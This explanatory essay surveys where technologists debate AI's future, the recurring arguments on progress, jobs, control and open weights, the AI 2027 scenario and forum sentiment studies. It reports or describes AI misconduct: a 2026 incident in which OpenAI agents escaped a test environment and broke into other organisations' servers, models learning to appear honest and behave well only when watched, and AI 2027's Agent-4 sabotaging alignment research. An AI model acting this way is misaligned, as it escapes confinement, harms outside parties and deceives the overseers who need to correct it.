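# How technologists debate the future of AI, and whether competition undermines safety

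## Where do technologists discuss the future of AI, and in what terms?

Software developers, AI researchers and company founders have argued about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) in public, mostly online, since the 1990s. They disagree about how capable AI systems will become and how soon, whether people will keep control of them, and who should decide how fast the work goes. In recent years the argument has come to centre on the claim that companies and countries racing each other leave too little time, money and attention for making AI safe.

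"Technologist" is a loose word. Here it covers professional programmers, AI researchers, people who found or invest in technology companies, and amateurs who know enough to follow the technical work. These groups overlap; Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for example, has been a programmer, a founder and an investor.

### The vocabulary

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run the model, it has open weights. The developer can't recall weights after publishing them, which is one reason people disagree about the practice.

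AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither term has an agreed test, which causes a good deal of confusion over timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Two people whose timelines differ by ten years may simply have different levels in mind. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress speeds up. People who expect this effect to be large tend to expect superintelligence soon after AGI.

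Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety work is the broader effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, through research, testing, monitoring and security. A model can be aligned with its user and still be unsafe, because it could help that user build a weapon.

p(doom), half a joke and half a serious number, is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. People often quote theirs without saying what counts as doom, by what date, or whether the figure assumes that someone builds superintelligence at all. A 10% chance within ten years is a much more alarming claim than a 10% chance ever.

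People arguing about competition often� refer to a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its standards because the others do or might. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, and a pause is the extreme case. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Critics of regulation often warn of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the established companies they are supposed to restrain.

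### From mailing lists to Slashdot

Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that began in 1980, hosted early arguments about machine minds in groups such as comp.ai.philosophy. It had no voting, so a post kept getting attention if people replied to it, and provoking people drew replies as effectively as informing them.

The Extropians mailing list was smaller and had more influence on what came later. The Extropy Institute ran it in the 1990s for people, many of them libertarians, who hoped that technology would extend human life and abilities without limit. Members earned respect by working out strange ideas at length. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists among the notable members the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe.

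In September 1998 the list took up the "singularity", a term that the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had popularised for the upheaval that superhuman intelligence would bring. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson complained that many people saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, and he tried to hold everyone to Vinge's version. Vinge answered that he claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than past progress. He then ranked the possibilities, putting a very sudden takeoff (a jump from roughly human to far superhuman ability) first, and a future in which no singularity happened because programmers never mastered the complexity of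 large software second. Hanson gave up on the focused discussion.

Some veterans of the Extropians list still debate AI. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced an offshoot of the list that would pool its members' money, brains and influence. At the time he wanted superintelligence to arrive. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports on an online debate about AI between Yudkowsky and three other veterans of the list, and describes him as a former evangelist for superintelligence who radically changed his mind.

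Slashdot, which two college students started in 1997 under the slogan "News for Nerds", brought this kind of argument to a much larger audience of programmers and system administrators. Editors picked stories from readers' submissions. The software gave a few points each to randomly chosen readers in good standing, who used them to raise or lower comments' scores on a scale from −1 to +5, with labels such as "insightful", "funny" and "troll". Many people read only the highest-rated comments, so short, clever comments posted early tended to do better than careful ones posted late.

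### Hacker News and Reddit

Hacker News has been the main general forum for programmers and start-up founders since Paul Graham created it in 2007. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Graham co-founded, owns it. Readers submit links and vote on them. According to Hacker News, the basic ranking formula divides a story's points by a power of its age, so even popular threads sink fast. User flags, moderators' decisions and software that demotes overheated discussions also affect ranking, so an AI thread with many votes can still drop if people are quarrelling in it.

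Hacker News moderators want curious discussion. In its guidelines, the site asks commenters to answer the strongest plausible reading of what someone wrote and to avoid shallow dismissals. It also bars AI-written comments and insinuations that other users are shills, which matters in threads where some commenters probably do work for the companies under discussion. Altman (2015), in *New Hacker News Guideline*, announced a further rule against "gratuitous negativity" while he was president of Y Combinator, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Y Combinator's ownership of the site is an obvious worry, but Hacker News maintains that its staff are editorially independent and that they moderate less when the topic is Y Combinator or one of its companies. In practice, commenters reward first-hand technical detail and criticize marketing. They have also split over venture capital and government regulation,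 which were among the divisive subjects when Anaconda used a language model to rate the mood of comment threads up to mid-2023.

Reddit is a collection of forums called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. TNW (2026) puts it at more than 130 million daily visitors across over 100,000 communities. Anyone with an account can vote, so the posts that do well in each forum are the ones its regulars already like, and the regulars differ widely between forums. On r/singularity, people discuss AI alongside what *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) calls "speculative questions about technological and existential transformation". The members of r/accelerate want AI to arrive faster, but 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that its moderators had banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery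 or created a god.

The moderators of r/programming, which has 6.9 million members, banned posts about large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for a trial period in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content*. They still allowed technical posts on machine learning. Someone reading r/programming that month would have come away with the opposite idea of what Reddit users think of AI from someone reading r/accelerate. The University of Rochester reports that the technology forums were more sharply divided over AI than the general public in the months after ChatGPT's launch.

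### LessWrong, the EA Forum and the blogs

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of the Sequences, his series of about 700 blog posts on clear thinking. Its users are mostly young, male and technically educated, and many work in software or AI research. In the site's guide, newcomers are asked to state their beliefs as probabilities, such as "a 1% chance or lower" instead of "extremely unlikely". That habit probably helped the term "p(doom)" catch on. Users can vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it, which gives good arguments for unpopular views some protection from being voted down.

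On LessWrong, votes count for more when they come from users whose own posts have done well, whereas on Hacker News a user's high score does not raise the rank of their posts. LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears and hold those about AI to a particularly high standard. They welcome challenges to common positions but expect the challenger to know the earlier arguments. These practices lead to long, well-informed posts, but they also mean that the people who stay have read the case for AI danger and mostly take it seriously. LessWrong's staff say openly that their main motive is to make the arrival of powerful AI go well.

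The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of its users work for charities, research groups and funders concerned with AI risk. The forum advises users to give a post a strong upvote because it will help people do good, not merely because they agree with it. Like LessWrong, it has a separate vote for agreement, which according to the forum has no effect on what readers see first. Its rules on machine-written text are looser than those of Hacker News. Writers must disclose such text if it makes up more than 10% of a post, and bots may take part if their names identify them as bots.

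Several individual writers have comment sections that work as forums. The largest is probably Astral Codex Ten, where the psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes about AI among many other things; its predecessor, Slate Star Codex, drew much of LessWrong's audience away after 2013. Programmers, doctors, economists and AI researchers argue there in threads of hundreds of comments. Alexander often follows a big post with a second one that reprints and answers the best replies, so commenters who correct his mistakes have a real chance of being heard.

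### X

Researchers at the frontier labs post mainly on X, as do founders and investors. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes how the people who make AI news also debate it there and sometimes break it. X rewards posts that get attention and has no separate vote for quality. The Daily Dot's *Why "vagueposting" exploded on social media* (2026) traces the fashion for cryptic half-sentences to one post about a water bottle that drew tens of millions of views. The post had nothing to do with AI, but lab employees' hints about unreleased models benefit from the same interest in cryptic posts.

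Serious posts on X can also reach more people than any forum could. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a thread that set out his safety concerns, and the post passed 100 million views, according to Axios. A LessWrong post with the same content would have reached a few thousand people, most of whom had already heard such concerns. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, added that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade. That p(doom) figure is unusually clear about both the outcome and the time frame.

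### The main camps

People who expect disaster, such as Yudkowsky, believe that nobody knows how to align an AI much smarter than its makers, and that humanity might not recover from the first serious failure because such a system would not let people correct it. Most of them want governments to stop the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to align it. Opponents call them "doomers", a label that some accept and others resent.

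Accelerationists see technology as the main reason people are less poor and sick than they used to be, and believe that every year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented. The effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, took shape on X in 2022. Its supporters fear a small group of companies or officials controlling AI more than they fear AI itself, so many of them favour open weights.

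A third view is that AI is an important but ordinary technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for it in 2025, comparing AI to electricity. They argue that its effects will take decades to spread even if the models improve quickly, because factories, hospitals and courts change slowly, and that societies can adapt with familiar tools such as liability law and safety standards.

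Some critics, prominently Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, care most about present harms. They point to biased decisions about jobs and policing, surveillance, the use of artists' and writers' work without payment, and the power that a few firms have gathered. Many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction that flatters the companies by making their products sound all-powerful.

Finally, some people build AI despite worrying about its dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They reason that someone will build powerful AI regardless, so it is better for careful people to be in front. Hubinger, who gave his estimate while working at a frontier lab, belongs to this group, as did Coxon until he left.

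Many technologists fit none of these descriptions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, expects machines to match people eventually, but he doubts that language models will do so and dismisses fears of extinction. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes the danger seriously but still wants to speed up technological development, starting with technologies that favour defence over attack. Many programmers use AI every day, complain about its code, and have no settled opinion about superintelligence.

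### Where AI stands in December 2026

Old forum posts should be read with their dates in mind. The strongest public models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. Models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. At the leading labs, AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research, so recursive self-improvement is no longer purely speculative. The ability to control these systems has not kept up with what they can do. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

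## Which arguments about the future of AI keep returning?

Technologists keep returning to five questions about AI: whether progress will continue, what it will do to programmers' jobs, whether people could lose control of it, who should hold it, and whether those who warn about it mean what they say. All five came up in April 2025, when Hacker News users argued over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive within three years. We can now check some of the claims in that thread, and in much older ones, against what has happened since.

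### Is the progress real, and will it continue?

In October 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. (A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote.) AlexNet's five best guesses were all wrong for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up. In 2025 a Hacker News user who had reread the site's 2012 thread on the result exclaimed at the "crowd of NN doubters" in the comments.

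People who doubted neural networks in 2012 had reason to. Researchers had promised great things from them in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and both times progress stalled. AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs, and few other problems had datasets that large. The contest's photographs had attracted little interest when the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students released them in 2009, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But people who knew the field could see that AlexNet's winning margin was extraordinary. Yann LeCun told the New York Times that such a jump in accuracy was "very rare indeed" (Markoff, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, November 2012).

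Results soon contradicted the doubters. In early 2015, researchers at Microsoft in Beijing reduced the error rate on the same task to 4.94%, compared with an estimated 5.1% for people. Researchers took longer to find out whether the method would work on much besides pictures and speech.

Language models revived the argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. By 2025 the case for a wall was more specific. Models learn mostly from text that people wrote, the supply of good text is running out, and each improvement takes far more computing power than the one before, so progress should level off somewhere near human ability. In Tenoke's Hacker News thread *AI 2027* (2025), the user 9dev thought progress had already leveled off, and described "negligible performance gains" from exponentially growing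 computing power.

Another user argued a little later, in a thread on Marcus's criticisms of the scenario, that an AI that improved itself without new information from the world would be like a perpetual motion machine. Someone replied that programs had become superhuman at the board game Go by playing against themselves, and that code and mathematics offer similar practice because an AI can try things and see whether they work. A third user agreed with the sceptic in general but made an exception for pure mathematics and logic, where a mind cut off from the world can still check its own answers.

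That exception proved very important. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they can't have copied the solutions from human text, because no human had found them. The people who predicted in 2022 or 2025 that progress would soon halt were wrong. A much weaker version of their argument still applies to fields like drug development, where AI may well improve more slowly because testing an idea takes months of laboratory work or trials on patients.

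### What happens to programmers' jobs?

Programmers have been automating their own work since the first compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions. There are far more programmers now than there were then, because software became cheaper and people wanted more of it. Typing code was also never the hardest part of the job. Someone has to find out what the customer needs, choose a design that will still work after five years of changes, and take responsibility when the software fails.

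Pessimists reply that language models, unlike compilers, are getting better at those other things too. They also worry that if a senior engineer with a team of AI agents can do the work of several juniors, companies will have little reason to hire juniors. It isn't obvious where the next generation of senior engineers would then come from.

Two developers in the April 2025 thread drew different conclusions about the same tools from their own work. One, who had just seen a colleague submit 50 lines of generated code for something that needed a single element on a web page, called the models' output "good-looking garbage" and his own job "very, very secure". The other, a web developer, thought AI was close to automating 60–80% of the work he had done by hand two years before. He added that the remaining 20–40% might not follow quickly.

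Early measurements didn't settle whether AI speeds up programming. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers and found that tasks took them longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, whose median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. Kokotajlo's research group cites both results in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). I trust the trial over the survey for the period it covers, because METR's developers also believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

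The tools then improved a great deal. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that by the summer of 2026 Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own coding agent. "Good-looking garbage" is therefore no longer accurate as a general description. The prediction about job security is harder to judge. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers kept their jobs. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic probably explain some of the fall. Still, the pessimists expected this pattern, and it resembles what Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted for late 2026, which was "turmoil" for junior engineers and high pay for people who can manage teams of AIs.

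### Could AI escape human control?

The argument that AI could turn against people starts with how developers train models. Developers can reward only the results they are able to check. If a grader can't tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest, both earn the same reward, and the model may learn to look good instead of being good. A capable system with its own goals would also have a reason to behave well while people were watching, because they might otherwise retrain it or switch it off. Neither behavior requires the AI to hate anyone. The problem gets worse as models improve, because people can check less of what the models do.

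Sceptics answer that a flawed model is still far from uncontrollable. Developers can restrict what it can access, monitor it with other models and shut it down. It also needs a lot of expensive hardware. In Tenoke's thread, the user torginus mocked the idea that an AI could copy itself to the kind of data centre "everyone supposedly just has lying about".

Vitalik Buterin made a more careful objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Buterin pointed out that the AI has 2030 technology while its victims seem to defend themselves with 2025 technology. If progress gives attackers extraordinary powers, it should give defenders some too. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could easily cause extinction, but only if the defenders' own AI systems act in their interest.

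The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face settled a smaller question by showing that AI systems can escape confinement and do serious damage without anyone telling them to. OpenAI's agents didn't need to move their own weights elsewhere or find a spare data centre, the step that torginus thought absurd. They also didn't come close to a lasting takeover.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, anticipated something like this. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he guessed that by August 2027 several agents would have tried to escape their data centres, and that only alignment researchers would care. The escape attempts happened about a year earlier than he guessed, and his view that so few people would care looks too pessimistic, given how many read Coxon's resignation thread.

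### Who should hold it?

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter organised by Microsoft. The 235 signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, the Linux Foundation and Y Combinator, the owner of Hacker News. OpenAI signed later. Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open-weight models.

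The signatories argued that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Someone can break into a closed model or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies provide all advanced AI, each one becomes a "single point of failure" for everyone who depends on it. With open weights, thousands of researchers can look for weaknesses and build safeguards.

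Many programmers find a political argument more persuasive. The argument is that whoever controls a very powerful AI that nobody else has could use it to take control of much else. In Tenoke's thread, the user kmeisthax wrote that "centralization is the path to dictatorship" and proposed making a model that meets strict safety criteria and giving everyone a copy, so that no group gains by hoarding it.

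Anthropic didn't sign, and it published a reply three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States has, and that people might use open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who attempts such an attack. Once the weights are public, anyone with some skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Openness helps defenders find flaws, but they also have to repair hospitals' computers and stockpile vaccines, which takes longer than it takes an attacker to download a model.

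Both sides are arguing for what suits their business. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Their positions therefore deserve a close reading, and they are more alike than they appeared in the headlines. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. The company did want a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the mass use of one model's outputs to train a competing model. The signatories defended distillation as an ordinary technique, while accepting that misappropriation is a separate matter.

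A US ban on American companies publishing model weights would be less useful now than it might once have been, because people everywhere could still download strong Chinese open models, which are only some months behind the best closed ones. That short gap ought to worry supporters of openness too, because if a closed model learns to do something dangerous, the world may have less than a year to prepare before an open one can do it.

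Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed about a more distant version of this question in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong. Buterin wanted individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that in the scenario's worse ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, at least not in time. Spreading AI widely protects people from a dictator who controls it, but does little to protect them from the AI itself. kmeisthax's proposal has the same gap, because it starts with a model that somebody has already shown to be safe.

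### Do the people giving the warnings mean them?

Many programmers hear warnings about AI as advertising or as an attempt at regulatory capture. A company that says its product could threaten humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful. If it then asks for regulation, it may get rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. In Tenoke's thread, torginus called the scenario another appeal for regulation, and ohgr thought it was meant to attract investment. When someone asked what product the writers were promoting, the reply was that they were promoting their ego.

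The cynical account does not easily explain warnings from people who had nothing to sell. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before there was an industry. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Altman is harder to judge, because he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, and then helped to found a company to build it. One user compared this to warning that a potion could destroy humanity while working faster and faster to brew it.

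A company can warn about AI without giving anything up, so it makes sense to judge its sincerity by what it does when caution requires a sacrifice. A sincere company would support specific rules that bind it, even if they exempt smaller competitors. It would let outsiders inspect its systems and publish their findings, and it would hold back a profitable model if tests went badly. An insincere company would talk about distant dangers and general principles. It would welcome regulation only until a bill included penalties, and the restrictions it proposed would mostly affect other companies' products.

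In 2024, California came close to testing the theory that AI companies' warnings were a plot to get regulation. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model. Big companies hoping to burden small rivals should have disliked the exemption for cheaper models, but if they wanted official approval, they should have liked the rest of the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition counts against the theory. It also casts doubt on the company's sincerity, because Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing system the year before, although OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. Anthropic pushed for amendments that weakened the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, which was a better response than its competitors' but not a great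 sacrifice.

Other evidence is weaker than people think. A sincere company and a cynical one could both state Anthropic's position on open weights. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter is also weak evidence because signing it required almost no sacrifice, even though tools for slowing development could one day cost the signatories' employers a lot of money.

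The claim that warnings about AI's dangers are pure marketing is wrong about many individuals and unproven about the companies, which behave differently from one another. Sincere warnings can still be mistaken, and people can exploit a danger even if it is real.

### "AI 2027" and its critics

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander turned their material into a readable story. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

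*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI that can do AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has far fewer chips. In early 2026, an AI called Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's work on better training methods by 50%. China steals the weights of its successor, Agent-2. By June 2027, OpenBrain is running hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 and making about a year's worth of progress on those methods every month. The next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. The safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging alignment research so that it can make its successor loyal to itself. The team wants to stop using Agent-4, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

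Someone leaks the team's memo to the press, and the government joins a committee that oversees the company. *AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds a successor to serve its own ends, and in 2030 the AIs wipe out humanity.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker model that reasons in plain English, so that people can read its reasoning. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the delay, but slowly pulls ahead again after the president gives it the computing power of its American rivals. It eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of executives and officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that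 they preferred the choice to slow down, but that they would not recommend either ending as a plan.

A stored copy of the Hacker News thread shows 949 points and 621 comments. The most common complaint was that the story was too far-fetched and too precise. The user ikerino found the opening reasonable but said the story "quickly starts reading like science fiction". zmj replied that the AI of 2025 would also have sounded like science fiction three years earlier. ddp26 told people to read the supporting research, which gives ranges of dates and would also fit a similar story that took eight to ten years.

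The difference between the most likely year for AGI and the median estimate caused a lot of confusion. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Harms explained in MIRI's essay that a story made of the most likely next steps leaves out wars, tariffs, scandals and other surprises, which usually slow things down more than they speed them up. He predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast.

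In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that AI progress was running at about 65% of the pace it had predicted.

| What the scenario predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached a rate of about $20 billion |
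| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Competitors 3–9 months behind the leader | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |

The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published their calculations and admitted that one of their original graphs contained an error and that some of their successful predictions had been easy. They also found that AI was speeding up research less than they had expected, mainly because they had overestimated the initial speedup. One of the graders later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

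An outside scorecard from April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were either too early to test or "emerging", a label that could be applied generously. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company whose staff had expected slower progress from the start, found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality after a year. Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast to a later date during 2025. In early 2026 he brought it forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that can fully automate coding.

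Commenters who called the whole scenario fantasy were therefore wrong about its first part, which is also the easiest to predict. The harder predictions begin in 2027, when the scenario has AI research speeding itself up many times over, and a good record on 2025 is much weaker evidence for those.

Other users attacked the writers instead of the forecast. One asked why the biggest predictions always come from people who "aren't deep in the tech side of it". Defenders pointed to Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI and to his 2021 forecast, in which he foresaw restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Critics found mistakes in the same forecast, such as models that take a year to train. Bjorkbat argued more persuasively that people called "superforecasters" have usually shown skill at predicting only the next year or two, which fits the results so far fairly well.

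Some readers also found the scenario "sinophobic" because DeepCent keeps up by stealing. MugaSofer answered that it showed Chinese researchers doing impressive work with too few chips, about six months behind. That estimate of the gap has been accurate so far. The scenario also had China start merging its leading AI developers into one national project in mid-2026, and there is no sign of that yet. Harms had doubted it would happen because he thought China's leaders were comfortable following a little way behind.

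A few users thought the scenario made politics look too sensible. The user ks2048 laughed at the idea of the White House as "some rational actor", and another expected much more public resistance. Most of the White House scenes are set in 2027, so that argument can't be settled yet. Others complained about the happy ending, which, as kmeisthax noted, avoids a coup by AI only by giving a handful of people everything they would need for a human one. The scenario discusses the same danger at length, so this is less an error in the forecast than a reason to want a better plan.

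The story's most important mistake so far is the size of the leader's advantage. OpenBrain can slow down because it is months ahead of its American competitors and can take over their computers. Harms objected in April 2025 that the real companies were much closer together, and he was right. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's group published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), in which two strong rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. A one-month lead gives a company much less time to investigate a suspicious model.

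Rodriguez and Cox note that millions of people read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some critics concluded that the scenario had taught him to fear China more than AI. It's at least as likely that he already did, and it's surprising that he didn't rule out a pause.

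"AI 2040: Plan A", a sequel the same team published in July 2026, describes what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of alignment work. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the current path was a "really scary status quo" and that the change should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

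## What do counts and surveys show about technologists' views?

Hand-picked threads from Reddit or Hacker News can support almost any account of what technologists think. Researchers have tried to do better by using software to analyze thousands of comments and by surveying large groups of AI researchers and programmers. The surveys have been more informative.

### Reddit and Twitter

Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, gathered 33,912 comments about AI posted in 388 Reddit forums during roughly the first six months after ChatGPT's launch. They concluded that people in technology forums were "more polarized" than people elsewhere.

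For that comparison, the researchers used the ten forums with the most comments on AI. They classed seven as technology forums, including r/singularity and r/ChatGPT, and three as non-technology forums: r/Futurology, r/slatestarcodex and r/wallstreetbets, where people swap investment tips. Classing r/slatestarcodex as non-technology is odd, because it grew out of Scott Alexander's old blog and many of its members are programmers. The University of Rochester, where the researchers worked, presented the result as a contrast with the general public, but these three forums don't represent the public.

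The measure of polarisation is also weak. Qi and colleagues used LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists, such as positive and negative emotion words. Comments in the technology forums scored 0.056 higher for positive emotion and 0.102 higher for negative emotion. LIWC normally gives these scores as percentages of all the words in a text, so the differences are about half an extra positive word and one extra negative word per thousand. The positive difference passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. More emotional language also needn't mean more division. If everybody in a forum loved AI's abilities and hated its mistakes, the forum would score high on both lists even though its members agreed.

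Another part of the study provides better evidence of division. The researchers had ChatGPT label each comment positive, neutral or negative. Comments from r/technology, r/artificial and r/aiwars made up a larger share of the negative comments than of the positive ones, while those from r/singularity, r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT made up a larger share of the positive ones. Jiebo Luo, who led the research, thinks technologists hold stronger opinions because they know more about the subject. A simpler explanation is that people join r/ChatGPT to learn to use a product better and r/aiwars to argue about AI art.

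Across all the forums, people were more positive when they discussed using the models than when they discussed the AI industry, art or jobs. The most popular topic was whether AI could be conscious or truly intelligent, with 1,488 comments. Job automation drew 581.

Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni looked at a longer period, using 28,819 Reddit comments on AI from March 2015 to May 2024. The share of negative comments rose from 31.9% before ChatGPT's release to 35.1% after it. They suggest that direct experience of powerful AI makes people more worried, but the rise is small, and different people were commenting in 2024 than in 2015.

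Experts were already a little gloomier than other people who posted about AI in 2017. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017) compared about 33,000 Twitter users with 30 people whom IBM had listed as AI influencers. The influencers' posts were 38% more negative, although they still contained three times as much positive emotion as negative. The list had only 30 names, including Elon Musk and Gary Marcus, so a few prominent critics could have produced the difference.

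### Hacker News

Hacker News users are fairly friendly to AI when shown a working program. Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions*, collected 2,195 stories from May 2022 to May 2024 that linked to open-source AI projects, and used a language model to label the tone of the 4,476 direct replies. The usual tone was neutral, and positive comments outnumbered negative ones throughout the two years.

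At least 19% of the people who posted the stories had worked on the project themselves, so commenters were often talking to someone who had just built a tool and given it away, which probably made them kinder. Liking a free tool also doesn't show what someone thinks about AI's future. One of the enthusiastic comments praised a browser extension that used ChatGPT to summarise articles, but the commenter could have thought an AI catastrophe likely or unlikely.

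In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach analyzed 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments and got a much more negative result, with nearly 65% classified as negative. The data covers every subject on the site, so the figure is useful mainly as a baseline. If two-thirds of the comments in an AI thread are negative, that is about normal for Hacker News.

Dubach warns that the software may have labelled too much text as negative, although five other models also gave more negative than positive results. Most of the text it labelled negative was technical criticism and complaints about the industry, not personal abuse. The main model, DistilBERT, usually comes in a version that labels every text either positive or negative, with no neutral option. That could explain much of the difference from the largely neutral comments that Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues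 found.

### What forum counts miss

Counting comments gives more weight to people who comment often. In Qi and colleagues' data, 249 people wrote the 1,227 comments from r/aiwars, or about five each, whereas 1,864 people wrote the 2,440 comments from r/technology. Of the comments from technology forums, 44% came from r/singularity. The data also leave out people who read these forums without posting, who are usually the majority.

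Votes then change which comments and posts people see. Dubach found that negative posts on Hacker News averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts. If 65% of the posts were negative, the rest must have averaged about 14. Dubach can't tell whether readers reward negativity or whether controversial subjects attract both criticism and votes. Either way, someone who reads only the front page will think the site's submissions are more hostile than they are.

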